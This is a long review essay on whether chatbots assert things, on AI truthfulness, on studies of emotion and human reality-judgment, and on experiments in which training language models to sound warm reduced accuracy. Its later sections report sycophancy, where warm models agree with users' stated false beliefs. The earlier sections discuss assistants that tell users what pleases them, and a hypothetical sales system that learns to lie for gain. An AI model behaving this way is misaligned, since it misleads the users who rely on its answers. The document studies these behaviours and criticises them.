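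Löhr's argument relies on the fact that people cannot help describing chatbots as stating and promising things. But people also say that a clock says half past four, and nobody feels owed an apology when it is wrong. There is a responsibility gap only if the chatbot really made a statement that someone must answer for, which is the question at issue. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out a danger in Löhr's preferred solution. Leighton thinks language models are sensitive to the norms of speech but cannot bear responsibility under them, and that confusing the two may let developers and institutions avoid answering for the harm their systems cause. A legislature could also make the company behind a chatbot liable for its false statements. Löhr accepts that new laws can fill some responsibility gaps, but he thinks neither people nor companies can fill this one.

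Sometimes it is easy to tell who is responsible for a claim that a chatbot generated. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that someone who asserts a claim in public should stake some reputation on it. A journalist who publishes a chatbot's paragraph under her own name stakes her reputation on it, and readers can blame her if it is false.

People with blunted emotions can still make assertions, which raises a different difficulty for the argument. A witness whose medication has left him unable to feel shame and barely able to feel fear might tell a court that the getaway car was red. The court would accept this as testimony, and if he was lying, it could punish him for perjury without asking whether he felt bad about it. Swindlers who feel no guilt are an even clearer case. They are lying when they tell investors that their money is safe, and lying in this way requires asserting something.

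These examples suggest that assertion does not require shame or guilt. They do not refute Butlin and Viebahn's weaker requirement, because the witness still wants to stay out of prison and so has interests that a sanction can harm. A human speaker with no interests at all could test that requirement, but such a speaker is difficult to find.

Feeling matters more to some other speech acts than to assertion. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz describe an apology as a way of expressing remorse, taking responsibility and repairing trust, and they give reasons to doubt that chatbots can do this. An assistant might give the wrong time for a film, then apologise and give the right one when the user complains. The apology may be empty without remorse, but the user still learns when the film starts.

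Even if the argument from sanctions succeeds, it does not explain why chatbots make mistakes. The thermometer with the complaint button gets more accurate after each recalibration, although it has nothing to lose and asserts nothing.

### Whether chatbots produce bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech made without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing through a seminar on a book he hasn't read doesn't care whether his remarks are true, as long as they sound informed. In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, whether it is true or false.

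"ChatGPT is bullshit" mainly argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that resembles human writing. The paper calls the product of this indifference "soft" bullshit, which requires no plan to mislead anyone. "Hard" bullshit also involves misleading the audience about the speaker's aims. The paper suggests, less confidently, that ChatGPT may produce this too, since its function is to seem like an ordinary partner in conversation.

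Routledge replies in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that the argument has implausible implications. Routledge's shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), gives the example of a singer, who is indifferent to whether the lyrics are true but is hardly bullshitting. Routledge thinks the bluffing student is a bullshitter because of his ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. Hicks and his co-authors could answer that soft bullshit needs no such motive, but then the singer would also be producing soft bullshit, and the word would no longer be much of a criticism.

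Routledge also denies that chatbots are indifferent to truth in any sense that matters for accuracy. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the word that makes the sentence true. How often the most probable word is accurate depends on the training data and later training. Assistant training often rewards accuracy directly, and some models mainly decline to answer questions they would have got wrong. The design that Hicks and his co-authors describe is closer to a pure text predictor than to a current assistant.

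Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "care". Hicks and his co-authors say that ChatGPT cannot care about truth because it cannot care about anything. If caring is a feeling, they may be right, but accuracy does not require the feeling, since a bored accountant can get every figure in a tax return right. If caring means that the truth affects what one says, many chatbots care to some degree, and researchers can measure how much.

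The charge is more convincing against particular habits. A sycophantic assistant resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter because its answers are shaped to please the user rather than to be correct. Routledge suggests calling this "botlicking" and calling confident but baseless explanations "botsplaining". Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" without mentioning intentions, as a false statement selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no effort to make it true. A sales system that learned to make whatever claims led to a purchase would produce lies in this sense, even if nobody had intended to deceive customers.

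None of this settles whether chatbots assert anything. The student in the seminar asserts things, but carelessly. If chatbots were just like him, they would be speakers too, though irresponsible ones.

### Whether users are playing a game of make-believe

Mallory thinks that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless. According to many theories of language, words get their meaning from the speaker's intentions, from conventions that the speaker follows, or from the right causal links to the world, and he argues that chatbots have none of these. To explain how people still learn things from chatbots, he proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the outputs have meaning. He applies this only to chatbots that existed in 2023, such as ChatGPT and Siri.

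Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It played a therapist called DOCTOR by turning users' remarks back into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum took this as evidence that the program had caused delusional thinking in a normal person. Mallory finds that unlikely. If she had believed that a new kind of person was living in the computer, she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was imagining a conversation, as an audience does at a play, and wanted privacy while she did it.

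Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks people use pocket calculators in a similar way. They pretend to ask a question and receive an answer, and they can trust the result because the symbols the calculator displays match correct arithmetic. On his view, a chatbot's factual answer is a line spoken by a fictional character, but it can still be a good guide to the facts.

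Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account, which treats chatbots as fictional characters, makes a modern chatbot no different in kind from a calculator. Mallory accepts this and compares newer chatbots to newer computer-game characters, which are more convincing than Pac-Man but no less fictional. Williams and Bayne think chatbots differ from calculators in more than appearance, because language models seem to have internal states that partly resemble beliefs. They also note that Mallory defends his account by comparing it with scientific models, which some philosophers treat as make-believe too. If every scientific model is a fiction in this sense, calling chatbots fictional does not clearly distinguish them from literal speakers.

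Mallory's account also has difficulty with the case of a user who asks a chatbot for a short story and then asks who won the 1966 World Cup. On this account both answers belong to a game of make-believe, so the difference between them has to lie inside the game. Mallory could coherently say that the imaginary character first tells a story and then states a fact, as a character in a novel can. But the user wants to imagine the story and believe the football result. Mallory's account, like its rivals, needs this distinction between imagining and believing, because it is the one that matters for telling fact from fiction.

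He also admits that some people aren't playing. Someone who argues furiously with an automated social media account, thinking it is a person, has made a mistake.

### Something close to assertion

Williams and Bayne propose a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. She may only half understand the word, and she cannot yet worry about her reputation for honesty. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, someone who has some of the features of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree. They think advanced chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mixture of features. A chatbot explains and defends its answers much better than a toddler does, but it may lack her experience of the things words refer to.

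Williams and Bayne first argue that many chatbot outputs have the function of informing people, and that chatbots switch between apparently different kinds of speech, such as warnings, questions and stories. They add that researchers who complain about hallucinations assume that some outputs present things as facts and others don't. They then argue that the usual objections show only that some of chatbots' abilities are partial. For example, they cite Marks and Tegmark's truth directions as evidence of states that are somewhat like beliefs. This evidence has the same limits as all truth probes, and Williams and Bayne acknowledge that their conclusion depends on future findings.

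Some philosophers think assertion does not come in degrees. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, say it is hard to make sense of partly performing a speech act. A bet, for instance, has either been made or it hasn't. But people learn to bet, and there may be no exact moment when a child who says "I bet you a million pounds" starts to mean it. The ability to bet can have borderline cases even if most cases are clear.

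Williams and Bayne also address the objection that the position makes assertion too easy, since the thermometer with the complaint button responds to correction and so might count as a proto-asserter. They reply that it has almost none of the other features, since it can't explain its readings or switch to telling a story. They think that if engineers added these abilities one by one, it would gradually seem less strange to say that the thermometer was close to asserting something.

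This seems the most reasonable position because it explains why both sides find their own view obvious, but it gives little practical guidance. If a person loses money by following a chatbot's advice, knowing that the chatbot has some of the features of an asserter does not tell her who is responsible.

### Truthfulness without honesty

People can demand true statements from a chatbot without settling these philosophical arguments. Truthfulness in Evans and colleagues' sense, unlike honesty, does not depend on what a system believes, so an inspector can check an assistant's claim that a film starts at eight by looking at the cinema's programme. Inspectors already do something similar when they test whether petrol pumps deliver the amount on the display.

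A system can also meet an honesty standard by coming to believe a false claim. If developers reward it for making a profitable false claim and penalise it for saying what it does not believe, believing the claim may be the easiest solution. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". Training can produce something like it, as in the models that learned from false documents that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint. A perfect lie detector might pass those models, because their answers could match what they represented as true, but a truthfulness check would catch the error.

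No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose a standard under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. A chatbot that repeated an error found in every reference book would not be negligent, but one that invented a court case might be. The standard can rise as systems improve. It borrows the idea of negligence from human law, but it doesn't require the machine to feel guilty or even to have known better, because it judges the machine by what a comparable system could have done.

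Evans and colleagues note that fear of personal liability helps stop employees from lying for their companies, but does not work on an AI system. They therefore want rules about who is indirectly responsible for the system's falsehoods. They also suggest creating bodies to rule on disputed statements and others to certify whole systems before release. Penalties would still have to fall on people who can lose money or a job, whether or not the chatbot is itself a speaker.

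Applying the standard requires somebody to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues worry that a government could take control of the body that decides and use it for censorship or propaganda. They want AI systems to remain free to propose unusual theories. Somebody also has to decide which outputs count as statements, which brings back part of the question about assertion. This part is easier to answer because an inspector can ask whether a reasonable user would take the sentence as a claim about the real world. That depends on the conversation, not on whether the chatbot has beliefs or feelings.

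## Studies of people whose sense of reality or emotion is altered or tested

Brain injuries and psychiatric conditions provide some natural tests of whether people rely on emotion to tell what is real. Psychologists have also looked for this link in healthy people. The kind of emotion varies by study and includes bodily warnings, a sense of familiarity and bad moods.

### Brain damage and misleading advertisements

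The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in the 1990s that people need emotion to make good decisions. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, the brain links a choice that turned out badly with the unpleasant bodily ("somatic") reaction that followed. When the person considers a similar choice later, some of that reaction returns, perhaps as a tight stomach, and steers her away before she has finished weighing the arguments.

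Damasio's evidence came mostly from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. In *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012) note that highly intelligent patients with this damage can fall for obvious frauds and often say a bad decision "feels right". These patients seem to still have feelings but get no warning that a decision is bad.

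Somatic markers guide choices, but telling fact from fiction also requires the right beliefs. Asp and colleagues connect the two using the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and can doubt it only afterwards, with effort. In their "false tagging theory", the prefrontal cortex creates doubt by attaching a negative feeling to an idea, much like a somatic marker. If this is right, a reader with ventromedial damage should fully understand a dubious advertisement but fail to doubt it.

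The study tested 18 patients with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex, and 10 healthy people. Each participant read eight advertisements, six of which counted towards the results. Those six were based on real advertisements that the US Federal Trade Commission had ruled misleading. One promoted luggage as having "American Quality", although it was made in Mexico and only inspected in Tennessee.

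Three of the six advertisements ended with a disclaimer that contradicted the misleading claim. For example, one promoted a pain reliever as free of its rivals' side effects but ended by warning that it could cause nausea. Participants then answered from memory on a seven-point scale from the misleading claim (1) to its denial (7).

| Average score (lower means more belief in the claim) | Ventromedial damage | Damage elsewhere | No damage |
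|---|---|---|---|
| All six advertisements | 3.89 | 5.25 | 5.10 |
| Three without a disclaimer | 3.24 | 4.86 | 4.83 |
| Three with a disclaimer | 4.54 | 5.64 | 5.37 |

The patients with ventromedial damage were clearly more credulous. Their injuries were also more than twice as large on average as the other patients', but the difference in credulity remained after the researchers controlled for size, and the two groups of patients scored similarly on intelligence and memory. The ventromedial patients' average of 3.89 was very close to the middle of the scale, so they were nearer to undecided than convinced. They doubted the advertisements with disclaimers more than those without, by about the same amount as the other patients did, although the two sets of advertisements were for different products. For the three advertisements with disclaimers, the ventromedial patients differed significantly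 from the healthy group only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone.

The study has two larger gaps. First, it scored no honest advertisements, so it cannot show that the patients were worse at telling honest claims from misleading ones. They might have agreed more with whatever they read. Second, the researchers did not measure anyone's feelings. The results fit a missing emotional tag, but they would fit equally well if the patients failed to compare the advertisement with what they already knew, a comparison that need not involve a feeling. The study also cannot show that the ventromedial region is special within the prefrontal cortex, because it left out patients whose damage was mainly in other parts of that cortex.

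### Confabulation and the order of belief and doubt

Someone who confabulates produces false memories or explanations without trying to deceive anyone. A patient who has been in hospital for a week might say that he was at the office this morning and describe a meeting there. According to Asp and colleagues, patients often confabulate soon after ventromedial damage, and some keep believing their stories despite obvious evidence against them. The false tagging theory explains this as a failure of doubt, in which an answer comes to mind from memory and the brain does not mark it as wrong.

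A language model that invents a birthday fails in a similar way, and some people prefer to call such errors "confabulation" rather than "hallucination". But the patient has emotions and may feel sure about the meeting, so feelings alone do not prevent this kind of mistake. It is less clear whether the check he lacks is itself a feeling, since he could also catch the error by noticing the hospital bracelet on his wrist and working out that he cannot have been at the office. Asp and colleagues suggest that patients with ventromedial damage have "compartmentalized minds", in which conflicting ideas are rarely brought together, but that description would apply equally well to a system without feelings.

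The same suggestion might explain why these patients can be stubborn as well as gullible. Asp and colleagues think the patients tend to keep whichever idea comes first, whether it is an advertiser's claim or the patient's own opinion. The advertising study did not test this, because none of the claims in it came from the patients themselves.

If Gilbert is right about healthy people, readers briefly believe every sentence of a novel. In *Most of the Mind Can't Tell Fact from Fiction* (Nautilus, 2019), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies similarly suggests that the parts of the brain that handle perception and emotion react to a story almost as though it were real, which would explain the paradox of fiction, while more rational parts recognize that it is not. On this view, a frightened cinema audience stays seated because it knows the film is fiction, even though its emotional response is much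 the same as it would be to real events.

### Capgras delusion

A person with Capgras delusion believes that an identical or nearly identical impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a partner or relative. The delusion is rare, but it is the best clinical evidence that a missing emotional response can lead to a false belief about what is real.

The usual explanation starts from prosopagnosia, a difficulty recognising faces. Some people with the condition still sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face, which electrodes on the skin can detect. According to *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*, the psychologists Ellis and Young proposed that the reverse happens in Capgras delusion. The man's wife looks as she should, but his body does not respond to her in the usual way, so she feels like a stranger.

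Later tests supported this. Most people respond more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but people with the delusion do not. However, the evidence is thin. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* describes it as coming from a handful of case studies of patients whose delusions had various causes.

A missing response also cannot be the whole explanation. In 1994 Tranel and Damasio described four patients with ventromedial damage who did not respond more strongly to familiar faces either, but did not think anyone had replaced their relatives. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) explains how such cases led to two-factor theories, in which the missing response suggests the idea of an impostor and a second factor stops the patient from rejecting it.

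Supporters disagree about the second factor. Some think that biased reasoning leads the patient from the odd feeling to the delusion. Others think that "she is an impostor" is a reasonable first explanation for such a strange experience, and that the fault lies in keeping the idea despite contrary evidence from friends, doctors and the woman herself. *What is Capgras delusion?* (2022) calls the second factor "impaired hypothesis evaluation".

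The four patients are weak evidence for so much theory. The neuroscientist Phil Corlett points out that two of them also had damage to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area further up and to the side. Two-factor theorists usually connect the second factor with damage there, so by their account those two patients should have had the delusion. *Measles, magic and misidentifications* (2019), a defence of the theory, replies that the theory's supporters had already discussed doubts about these patients in 2000 and had looked for better examples. It also argues that the theory does not depend on Capgras delusion, since it is meant to explain other delusions too.

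According to *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, a study of stroke patients with delusions about people's identities found that the injured parts of their brains were connected to two other regions. One is active when people find something familiar, and the other when something violates their expectations. This fits the two factors, although a region that responds to familiarity may do other things as well.

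The signal missing in Capgras delusion therefore seems to be familiarity, which the body registers as a mild emotional response. Its absence misleads patients because they have always had it before. A system that had never responded emotionally to faces would have no missing response to explain, and so no reason to suspect an impostor. Capgras delusion shows that losing a signal one relied on can lead to false beliefs, but it does not show that every believer needs that signal.

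The failure to reject the idea is more relevant to machines, and a role for emotion is harder to find in it. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe a young woman who said that she was dead. She agreed that dead people do not usually move or talk and that she did both, so she had the facts she needed to correct the belief, but she kept it.

A rival theory is that delusions come from faulty prediction errors, the brain's signals that something unexpected has happened. In one brain-imaging study, people learned which foods caused allergic reactions. In healthy participants, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded much more when a prediction failed than when it succeeded. The difference was smaller in people with schizophrenia who had delusions, as if confirmed predictions surprised them too. Ordinary events may then seem to need an explanation. Someone might conclude, for example, that the colours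 of the doors on a street are a secret message. If this is right, people with delusions feel too strongly that things are significant.

### When the world feels unreal

People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves, and often their surroundings seem unreal too, a symptom called derealisation. But they know that this is only how things seem. A woman with this condition might say that her kitchen feels unreal, like a stage set, but she would still believe it is real, so she would fill the kettle and expect the water to boil.

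*Presence Is Reality* reviews the few brain-imaging studies of the disorder. Some found more activity than usual in parts of the prefrontal cortex and less in the amygdala and hypothalamus, which are involved in emotion. One explanation is that the prefrontal cortex suppresses emotional responses too strongly. If so, dulled emotion can make people lose their sense of reality while they still know what is real, which is the opposite of what the claim about emotion predicts.

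These scans cannot show what causes what, because a person's emotional responses might weaken after the world begins to seem unreal. Depersonalisation also dulls emotion without abolishing it, and many people find the condition very distressing. They also had years of ordinary feeling before it began, so their cases cannot rule out the possibility that emotion is needed to learn to tell real from unreal, but not to continue doing it.

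Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, point out that a lucid dream feels real although the dreamer knows it is not. They distinguish between perceptual and cognitive levels of judging reality, which can disagree.

The feeling of reality also responds to things other than emotion. In *UnReal?*, people in virtual reality rated how real a scene seemed as the researchers distorted it. With one kind of distortion, the average rating fell from 75 for the unaltered scene to about 10 for the most distorted one. Visual distortion was enough to make the scene seem less real, whatever the participants' mood.

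### Telling seeing from imagining

Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceives from what one imagines. It is difficult because the brain uses much of the same machinery for both. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) give a possible reason for this overlap. Imagining whether a couch will fit through a door is useful only if the imagined couch turns as a real one would. A separate system for imagining would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system has learned about how objects move. Sharing one system avoids this duplication, but activity in it could then come from either perception or imagination.

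In the classic 1910 experiment, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of the participants noticed the pictures, apparently because they mistook them for their own mental images. This suggests that the brain discounts what a person sees when it matches what they intended to imagine.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this idea with a much larger sample. They asked people online to look at flickering visual noise, imagine tilted stripes and rate how vivid the stripes were. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise, matching the imagined ones for some participants and at right angles to them for others. The researchers then asked whether a pattern had really been on the screen. Each person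 could answer this only once, because anyone who had heard the question would start looking for real stripes.

People were more likely to say the real stripes were real when they matched the imagined pattern, whereas Perky's account predicts that people would miss them more often. Of the 272 participants in the analysis, 41% of those who had imagined the matching pattern said the stripes were real, compared with 25% of the others. Among people who saw the matching stripes, those who called them real also rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid, at 3.1 out of 5 compared with 2.2.

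A simple model accounts for these results. The brain adds the two signals together and compares the total with a threshold:

judge it real if V + αX > T

where V is the strength of the imagined signal, X is the strength of the signal from the eyes, α is the weight given to the eyes, and T is the threshold. People rarely mistake imagination for reality because V is usually too small to cross the threshold alone. But it sometimes does. In a second experiment with 339 people, no stripes appeared at all, and roughly one person in eight still reported seeing them. These people had rated their imagery as more vivid than the others had, even on the earlier trials.

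The model explains these judgments by signal strength, and nothing in it represents emotion. The experiments did not measure emotion either, so they cannot rule out that it influences such judgments. Dijkstra and Fleming also had to exclude many participants, mostly people who could not see the faint stripes well enough on their own screens. They suggest that Perky's result was either a fluke in a small sample or a product of its time. Few people in 1910 would have suspected a hidden projector, so they may have needed a stronger signal before calling something real.

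A follow-up study using brain scans, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, found that such confusions followed changes in the strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples. Scientific American reports that this region was more active when people said they saw a pattern, whether or not one was there.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea argue that people judge whether an image is real by its richness of detail and their control over it, as well as its strength, since they can turn an imagined couch just by wanting to, but not a real one. Neither detail nor control is decisive. Unwanted images come to mind by themselves, and attention gives people some control over what they perceive. The brain therefore has to weigh several imperfect cues against each other.

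These clues would not help much in judging whether a written text is fact or fiction. Readers see a sentence about Sherlock Holmes as clearly as one about Winston Churchill, and their mental pictures may not help either. In a study described in *Memory of Fictional Information*, people read similar stories labelled as either fact or fiction, and the label made no difference to the mental imagery in their memories. To know which kind of story they had read, they would have needed to remember the label or work it out from something else they knew.

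### Why a friend seems more real than Cinderella

Brain-imaging studies by the psychologist Anna Abraham and her colleagues address the difference between fact and fiction more directly. In the first, people read about situations involving real people, such as George Bush, or fictional characters, such as Cinderella. Reading about real people produced more activity in two regions, the anterior medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. Both are also active when people think about themselves or remember events from their own lives. This suggested that the brain might distinguish real people from fictional characters by their relevance to the reader.

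Abraham and von Cramon (2009), in *Reality = Relevance?*, tested this with three levels of relevance. In the scanner, 19 participants read short scenarios in which someone met or imagined one of the participant's friends or relatives, a famous person, or a fictional character, and judged whether each scenario was possible. Activity in both regions was highest for friends and family, lower for famous people and lowest for fictional characters.

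They suggest that real people may feel more real than fictional characters because we have more, and more varied, associations with them, which come to mind automatically. Most people know a few things about Cinderella, all from one story. Most people also know about a president's politics, family and appearance, have opinions about him, and may remember where they were when he won an election. They know even more about their friends.

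Some of the difference in brain activity between judging real and fictional people may come from the difficulty of the task. A person can meet a friend or a president but not Cinderella, so in one condition the correct answer for fictional characters was the opposite of the usual one. Participants were also slower and less accurate when judging fictional characters. Abraham and von Cramon acknowledge that only the comparison between friends and famous people avoids this problem. Those people are all real, so the least confounded result concerns relevance rather than reality.

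Personal relevance also differs from emotion. *The World According to Me* gives the example of a favourite coffee mug, which can be personally relevant to someone without being part of her identity. The mug need not stir any strong feeling. Abraham and von Cramon found that the activity extended into an area associated with emotion, but this is weak evidence that the participants felt something, and weaker evidence that they used the feeling to decide who was real.

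Relevance might affect how real someone feels, but it cannot explain how people decide who existed, and neither can James's appeal to interest. A devoted reader of the Holmes stories may know and care more about Holmes than about a forgotten Victorian minister without believing that Holmes existed.

### Emotion and false news

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested the link between emotion and belief in news headlines, the kind of material that causes most concern about machines. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, they asked 409 Americans how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then asked them to judge 20 political headlines, half of them false. People who reported stronger emotions tended to believe more of the false headlines, but not more of the true ones. This was true of pleasant feelings, such as excitement, as well as fear and hostility. The exceptions were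 feeling interested, determined, alert or attentive, which have more to do with thinking than with emotion.

A correlation like this could arise in several ways. People who give high ratings to every question, for example, would seem both more emotional and more credulous, although they should also have rated the true headlines higher. Martel and colleagues therefore ran four experiments, with 3,884 participants in total. They told some people that emotion leads to good decisions and asked them to rely on it when judging the headlines. They told others the same about reason. In three of the experiments, a third group received neither instruction.

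People told to rely on emotion found false headlines about 10% more believable than people given no instruction about emotion or reason. The effect was small. On a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"), the average rose from 2.20 to 2.32, so the typical answer was still closest to "probably false". Telling people to rely on reason made no detectable difference, perhaps because most thought they were already doing so.

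The effect did not appear in the fourth experiment, which recruited people through a different website, although those participants were also less likely to follow the instructions. The instructions were so heavy-handed that some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted. People told to go with their feelings may also rate a headline by how much they like it, without believing it any more.

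Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, then looked for the correlation again, with 422 people in Austria and headlines about COVID-19. Almost none of the predictions they had announced in advance came true. People in a more emotional state were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Unlike the earlier study, this one asked about emotions over the past few days instead of at that moment, and most of its participants were on the political left. But if the link between emotion and belief disappears so easily, it cannot be very general.

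Lühring and colleagues also asked how each headline made people feel. False headlines made them angrier than true ones. After false headlines, participants often wrote words such as "nonsense" and "fake", which suggests that many were angry because they had already recognised the headline as false. People who were especially good at spotting false headlines reported more anger at them than average, as did people who were especially bad at it. However, people who felt anxious about a false headline were more likely to believe it.

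In their view, these results fit the theory of "open vigilance" better than the idea that emotion makes people gullible. According to this theory, people are suspicious by default and accept a claim only after it passes checks, such as whether it fits what they know and whether they trust the source. Gilbert proposed the reverse order. The Austrian survey cannot be used to decide between the two theories, because it recorded people's judgments after they had time to think, and Gilbert's theory is about the first moment of understanding.

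Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues also found that anger is unusual. In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, they report that people were generally worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines provoked more emotion, except when that emotion was anger. Teaching people to suppress or rethink their emotions did not help them judge headlines better. If emotion had been causing the errors, reducing it should have helped, unless the training failed to change what people felt.

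Headlines that provoke more emotion usually make different claims too, so people may believe them because of the claim rather than the emotion. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of emotional wording by writing a calm and an emotional version of each claim. Two of the researchers, Pennycook and Rand, had also worked on the 2020 experiments, but this time emotion had the opposite effect. In three experiments, about 2,500 people believed the emotional versions 4% to 10% less than the calm ones. The drop was two and a half times as large for false headlines as for true ones, so emotional wording made people slightly better at telling them apart.

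This doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiments, which changed how people approached the headlines, not how the headlines were written. Phillips and colleagues even found that people in a worse mood believed the false claims more. But readers seem to have treated emotional wording as a sign of an unreliable source, which they could do without feeling the emotion themselves. In one experiment, belief dropped less for claims whose emotional version had upset people more in an earlier test, although the paper's discussion reports the opposite.

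Computers can also detect emotional wording. Phillips and colleagues used a small language model to measure it in more than 58,000 notes that users of the social network X wrote to correct or add context to others' posts. Readers were less likely to rate a note as helpful if its wording was more emotional. But judging truth by emotional wording has the same weakness as the older fake-news classifiers that judged style, whether a person or a machine does it.

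## Experiments that change emotion-like states in language models

Researchers can change a language model's emotional style, or its internal emotion-like states, far more precisely than they can change a person's feelings. If emotion helps separate fact from fiction, the right change should make a model more accurate. The best-known experiment of this kind was designed to change only how models wrote, but it made them less accurate.

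### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to give friendlier answers. They started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers with more empathy, informal language and validation, without changing the facts. They then trained the five models, which ranged from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the new answers. Human raters found the retrained models' answers warmer than those of the original models.

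A model can learn a warm style, writing phrases like "I'm so sorry you're feeling that way", without feeling sorry and perhaps without any change in its functional emotions. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a text leads readers to see good intentions behind it, so their experiment tests what happens when a model imitates caring speech.

The original and warm models answered 500 questions from each of three sets and 125 from a fourth set about conspiracy theories. They answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers, with people checking a sample.

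| Question set | Subject | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points across all models and question sets. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages are lower.

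The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. When users expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. This pattern looks more like people's reluctance to contradict an upset friend than a general sensitivity to emotion.

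Users sometimes also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." When they did, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Since the gap was already about 7 points without a stated belief, roughly 4 of the 11 points seem to come from extra sycophancy. The original models also made more mistakes when users stated false beliefs, so warmth training strengthened a tendency they already had.

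### Whether warmth caused the errors

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but when the researchers adjusted for length, the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

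In the most important check, the researchers retrained three of the five models on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral answers. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So training on these conversations did not by itself cause the warm models' extra errors. The comparison is slightly less clean for GPT-4o because its cold version needed a lower learning rate, so each training step changed it less.

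The researchers also tried telling three models to be warm, without retraining them. This often reduced accuracy too, but by less and less consistently.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment needed a simpler comparison: training the models on the original answers with their tone unchanged. They ran this comparison on three models with about 8 billion parameters each, using 15,870 conversations from the same collection. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

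| Question set | Change in accuracy, original tone (points) | Change in accuracy, warm tone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Retraining did about as much harm without the warm tone as with it. Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to the mismatch between the long chats used for training and the single factual questions used for testing.

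The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because their controls covered different models. The cold control left out the smallest models, which retraining may damage most easily. Shi and colleagues tested only small models and used about ten times as many conversations. A cold style might also improve accuracy, which would offset some of the damage from retraining. The gap between warm and cold models would then be larger than the harm from warmth.

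Still, retraining cannot be the whole explanation, because instructions to be warm can reduce accuracy without it. In one of Shi and colleagues' own experiments, such an instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones avoided this loss. The effect also varied by model. The same general instruction to be warm raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt helped it to reason.

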